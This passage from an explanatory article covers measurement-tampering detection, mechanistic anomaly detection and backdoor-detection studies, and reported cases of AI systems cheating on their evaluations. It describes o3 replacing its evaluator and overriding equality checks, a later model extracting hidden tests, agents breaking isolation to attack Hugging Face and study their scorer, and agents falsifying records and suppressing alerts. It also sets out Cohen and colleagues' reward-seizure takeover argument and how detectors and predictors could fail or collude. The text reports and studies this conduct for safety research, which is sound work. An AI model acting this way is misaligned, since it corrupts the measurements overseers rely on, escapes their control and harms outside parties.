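
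A practical detector also needs a cut-off score. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of the positive examples, without using the true outcomes, and set a cut-off meant to let through 5% of the fakes. The two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

It is less clear why exclusion fine-tuning works. When the researchers dropped the part that trains individual predictions on the excluded examples, the AUROC was 0.90, about the same as for the full method. They conclude that their explanation probably does not account for the result. The detectors also performed about as well when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. This suggests that the detectors mostly used patterns in the generated data, not the model's knowledge of Python, which weakens the vault result as evidence that a detector can draw on a model's understanding of a situation.

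Results on the other datasets were weaker. On the stories, probing for evidence did best but was far from perfect. Exclusion fine-tuning and the baselines either failed or tended to rank the examples in the wrong direction. On text properties, probing for evidence clearly beat the baselines but was well below the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

The two structural arguments may explain these failures. In the function dataset, an ordinary programming mistake often makes a function pass some tests and fail others, so mixed results are weak evidence of tampering and the probe trains on misleading labels. The text dataset has a similar problem, because mixed measurements can arise by chance. The predictors were also less accurate on these two datasets. Roger and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the failures reflect realistic weaknesses in the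 techniques or unrealistic data. The lack of a precise definition makes this harder to settle.

The best method, probing for evidence of tampering, failed on a variant of the stories in which a note stated whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe could learn whether the overseer would *find* evidence, which would miss tampering by a skilled forger who leaves none. Training an entire fresh model on the same labels worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95. Roger and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict measurements makes it attend to whether evidence will be found, which changes what the probe learns.

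The benchmark also puts no pressure on the model to evade the detector, although an agent trained against a detector may learn to do so, as in REALab. A reader of *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* raised the same problem, arguing that penalising detected tampering trains an AI system to avoid detection as well as tampering, and that a sufficiently capable system may earn more reward by evading detection. Redwood hopes that tampering remains so distinct inside the model that a fixed detector can still recognise it, but the 2023 experiments do not test this.

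Penalising an agent for mixed measurements could also leave too little data to train the probe, since the agent will produce fewer of them. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the model to tamper in a safer environment.

### Looking for an unfamiliar mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection builds on the idea that real and faked agreement have different causes. ARC proposes finding the normal reason for a model's prediction on trusted cases, then checking whether it also explains the prediction on a new case. Suppose the model predicts a steady image of the diamond because light keeps reflecting from the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, the image stays the same, but that explanation no longer holds because the swap disturbed the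 arrangement of atoms.

More formally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will look safe. Let D be a set of trusted inputs and x* a new one. The task is to determine how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on D, where E[f] is the average of f over D. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Here the input may look ordinary as long as the model processes it in an unusual way, and a strange input need not raise an alarm if the model processes it normally. The proposal depends on a formal account of what it means to explain a model's behavior, which ARC was still trying to develop in 2022.

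Even with such an account, there might be no efficient way to tell the mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the difficulty with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test whether n is prime, it picks a random smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes and most other numbers fail, but a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who knows only this test and uses it to search for a prime with a rare extra property may end up with a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI system that searches for plans predicted to show success may find one that tampers, and nothing in its predictor would distinguish that plan from one that actually succeeds.

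Mathematicians eventually found tests that separate the two kinds of number, and Christiano knows of no clear case where two distinct mechanisms cannot be distinguished efficiently. But he gives only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, interpretability methods would face the same obstacle, because no efficient procedure for recognising tampering would exist. Developers would then need some other protection, such as sensors that are harder to fool than the task is to do.

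### Tests on planted behavior

Later experiments have used behavior that researchers deliberately trained into models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They trained detectors on easy questions that the models answered normally, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish the two behaviors on harder questions with new names. One typical detector measured how far a model's internal activations were from their average on trusted examples.

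Detection was often nearly perfect on arithmetic. On the other tasks, the best detector scored between 0.64 and 0.99 for Mistral 7B and between 0.56 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the task. Llama's scores were low partly because it had not properly learned the faulty behavior on three of its five non-arithmetic tasks, which left little to detect. But it had learned the behavior on a text sentiment task, and the best score there was still only 0.74. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

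An approach that does not use activations has produced stronger results. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they record how well the altered model fits the trusted examples and how well it reproduces the original model's output on the new input. If the new input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, the two measurements should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation suggests a different mechanism.

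Their main tests concern backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. In one language model, the trigger was a user biography that described a software engineer. The new method scored an AUROC of 0.98 on this model, against 0.76 for the best of four detectors based on activations. On another model, which had been trained to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active, the new method scored 1.00 against 0.91. This is closer to the missing test of evasion, but the model was trained to evade detectors that read activations, not the new method. The new method also takes more compute than detectors that need a single pass through the model.

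These results may not carry over to measurement tampering. An attacker can attach a backdoor to any trigger, whereas a tampering system has to produce false observations that match what its overseers expect to see. Roger and colleagues also point out that backdoor datasets lack several measurements of one underlying outcome, which a model can predict well only by tracking that outcome. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separated the two behaviors in quirky models, but those models followed a planted rule and had no measurements to corrupt.

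## Recorded cases and scenarios of lost control

Researchers deliberately trained the misbehavior into quirky and backdoored models. Other AI systems have found their own ways to corrupt or exploit the measurements people used to judge them. Some tampered with the scoring or the information behind it, while others only exploited a test that was already easy to fool.

### A robot hand and its camera

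Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without giving them a reward function. People compared pairs of short video clips of an agent and picked the one closer to the behavior they wanted, and a program inferred a reward function from their choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot trained this way to grasp objects put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

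The human evaluators relied on the camera image, which correctly showed a hand in front of an object, but they were fooled because they could not judge depth from that angle. The robot did not alter the camera, so this looks more like exploitation of a weak test than tampering. The distinction is not sharp, though, because the hand also obstructed the view. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

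### Coding agents that changed their own scores

Later systems have interfered with the scoring itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, gave several models software and AI research tasks. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) uses "reward hacking" for any kind of cheating on these tasks. Most of its examples come from OpenAI's model o3.

| What o3 did | What this corrupted | Kind of case |
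|---|---|---|
| Returned the scorer's own copy of the answer and disabled a step needed for accurate timing | The measured running time | Input tampering, plus exploitation of the answer check |
| Returned an object that counted as equal to anything | The comparison with the correct answer | Reward-function tampering |
| Replaced the program that evaluated its solutions with one that always reported success | The whole score | Reward-function tampering |

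METR relied on these scores to judge what o3 could do. The first case comes closest to measurement tampering in the strict sense. METR asked o3 to write a fast program and measured both its speed and its correctness. Both measurements showed success, but o3 had not written a program that did the work quickly. The second case is harder to classify because o3 left the scorer's code alone but changed what the scorer's equality test did.

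In tests before o3's release, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of its task collections. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on another collection, RE-Bench, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. These figures cover every kind of cheating, including attempts to read answers that did not exist, so they do not show how often o3 tampered with measurements. They may also be too low, because when METR searched the same set of another model's runs with two methods, each method missed at least one of the five cases found in total.

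Some of o3's specification gaming was not due to ignorance of what the user wanted, although such ignorance could explain many older cases. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although it may have recognised that the situation was contrived. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports separate tests in which o3 was the most prone of five models to such behavior, often when its instructions forbade it.

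People who attempted METR's tasks for comparison had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated as the models did. In rare cases people started their clocks late, which is a simpler way to corrupt the time measurement.

o3's cheating did little harm. It described its methods openly, and its programs usually failed in obvious ways. This openness also made a simple form of detection possible, because o3 wrote out its reasoning before it answered. METR built a classifier to look for signs of reward hacking in that reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. METR reviewed the 15 cases with the highest scores and confirmed that the classifier had identified reasoning about reward hacking. OpenAI also supplied ten random cases from the rest, which is too few to show how many the classifier missed.

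METR warns against using such a classifier to punish cheating during training. The model might learn to cheat in ways the classifier cannot detect, as the agent trained against a detector did in REALab. METR would rather use the classifier to find loopholes in the scoring function and then close them.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

Cheating can make measurements hard to interpret even when a model doesn't alter them. METR (2026) evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Both are exploitation, because the model obtained information it wasn't supposed to have but did not change how the tests worked.

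METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
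| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven working weeks.

Each of the three treatments has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may mark the model down on tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding those runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement, and instead relied on other benchmark scores and long-term trends to conclude that the model was not far beyond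 its competitors.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect and report this behavior, it would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. But METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

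### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can exploit known software weaknesses. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research.

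Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use could not give them the access they needed. According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation, the agents found a general way to produce the required answers within four hours. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they looked for a way to fool that check. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it, and stealing answers seems to have been less important.

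OpenAI relied on the ExploitGym score to measure its models' abilities. In the period the investigators studied, which ended on July 13, the agents did not find a general way to bypass the scorer. The attack is therefore a borderline case, better described as preparation for tampering. Information about the scorer could help an agent only through its later decisions.

As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not implemented the check that worried the agents, so they could have passed with the cheat they already had. Adding measurements is supposed to make success harder to fake. The agents' belief in a second measurement made them work harder at faking it but did not persuade them to stop, and their efforts spread to another company's computers. Wijk and colleagues and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* report that, in this incident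 and others, agents have also falsified records of their own conduct or suppressed alerts about it.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot". METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, had already concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge.

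### From tampering to loss of control

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues on theoretical grounds that a sufficiently advanced agent would go much further. It considers an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations.

Suppose a supervisor presses a button to send the agent a reward whenever a kitchen is clean. The agent could attribute its rewards to the clean kitchen or to the button press. Its experience so far fits both explanations, because the supervisor has pressed the button only when the kitchen was clean. The agent can test them by pressing the button while the kitchen is dirty. If a reward arrives, the agent can rule out the kitchen explanation. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that the goal is for the reward to be sent. The agent therefore has an incentive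 to take control of the button.

The agent then has to keep control of the button, since people may try to take it back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent receives a reward of 1 for each day it holds the button and has a 1% chance per day of losing it for good. It can expect about 100 days of reward. If it reduces the daily risk to 0.1%, it can expect about 1,000. An agent that values all future days equally gains from every reduction in risk, so it always has a reason to use more energy and equipment to protect the button.

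An agent with a modest task could come into conflict with everyone in this way. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for needs such as growing food. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the researchers write that deploying such an agent would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

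The argument is about advanced agents because an attempt to seize the button can fail. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per day indefinitely, while a successful attempt earns 1 per day and a failed one earns nothing from then on. The attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 60% chance of success. A weak agent would do better to keep cleaning the kitchen, so its good behavior would be poor evidence of what it would do once it became more capable.

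Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including myopia (the principle behind MONA) and training agents to imitate people, but they have concerns about all of them.

How strong the conclusion is depends on the assumptions. The Oxford summary mentions two, but Cohen counts six in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, which puts the probability of such a catastrophe above 35%. If the six were independent, each would need a probability of about 84% for all of them to hold with a probability of 35%. Lowering just one to 50% would reduce the total to about 21%. (These are illustrative figures and not Cohen's own estimates.)

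### Whether trained systems seek reward

The argument is about an agent that plans to obtain reward, but a system trained with reward is not necessarily one. During training, rewards determine which behaviors become stronger. The robot in front of the camera did not need a concept of reward, or of the people watching it, to learn a movement they preferred on video. The trained system may just have habits that earned reward in the past, or it may pursue some other goal that led to the same behavior.

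A comment on *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* gives the example of a video game player who deliberately tries to get high scores because they enjoy the game or like to compete, without valuing reward for its own sake. In METR's tests, models cheated even though they received no reward for their scores. METR thinks they did so because cheating had earned them reward in training and the behavior carried over to similar tasks.

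The Hugging Face incident also offers some evidence against the simple theory that the agents were reward maximisers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do. This evidence is limited because the agents that organised these experiments often recruited others that had little of their budget left, and so had less to lose. Still, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

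If this objection is right, nobody can infer from the training method alone that a system will try to seize control of its reward. That removes a step from the argument of Cohen and colleagues, but it does much less to rule out tampering. o3 interfered with a timer although it would receive no reward for the result. A system with a goal other than reward could also have a reason to tamper. According to the same comment, control over the process that updates an agent is useful to it whatever its goal. METR likewise suggests that a misaligned model might cheat in training to prevent developers from training its goals away. The danger then depends on what goals a system has acquired, which developers cannot infer from its reward function.

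### What detection could do about a catastrophic action

Roger and colleagues propose using tampering detectors mainly for routine oversight. Overseers would collect several measurements of the effects of an AI system's actions and use a detector to train the system not to corrupt them. They could tolerate some missed tampering, as long as the detector learned from its failures and the miss rate kept falling. They would have to judge each action soon after it happened, perhaps within a week, so they could consider only its short-term consequences. If an AI system needed many small actions to gain control, overseers would have repeated chances to catch it.

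A single catastrophic action gives no such chances. Overseers cannot afford to examine every action closely, and the measurements arrive only after the system has acted. Roger and colleagues therefore suggest checking actions in advance:

1. The AI system proposes an action, and a measurement predictor forecasts what the measurements would show.
2. A detector looks for signs that the forecast depends on tampering.
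3. Overseers judge the action from the forecast and decide whether to allow it.

The tested detectors can all work without anyone carrying out the action. Developers could also train the predictor to forecast the overseers' verdict, which would make it quick to check every action.

But this requires much greater reliability than routine oversight does. The detectors did best on the vault dataset, but even there they sometimes ranked a fake positive above a real one, although no system was trying to evade them. A developer might accept occasional mistakes if each is small and correctable, but not if a single one could be catastrophic.

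The predictor is another weakness. Training makes its forecasts accurate on average but does little to prevent very rare errors. A predictor that is wrong about one action in a million will probably be wrong about a harmless one if its errors are random. But the safeguard fails in the case it was built for if that one error is a forecast that a takeover attempt will have good results.

Roger and colleagues worry that errors could coincide with takeover attempts in this way if the predictor colludes with the system that proposes the actions. They also suggest turning the acting system itself into the measurement predictor, in which case it would forecast the results of its own plans. If it were planning a takeover, it would have a reason to make the forecast look harmless. They think countermeasures may exist but are unsure that any would be practical, and they conclude that the detector would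 add little protection without such countermeasures.
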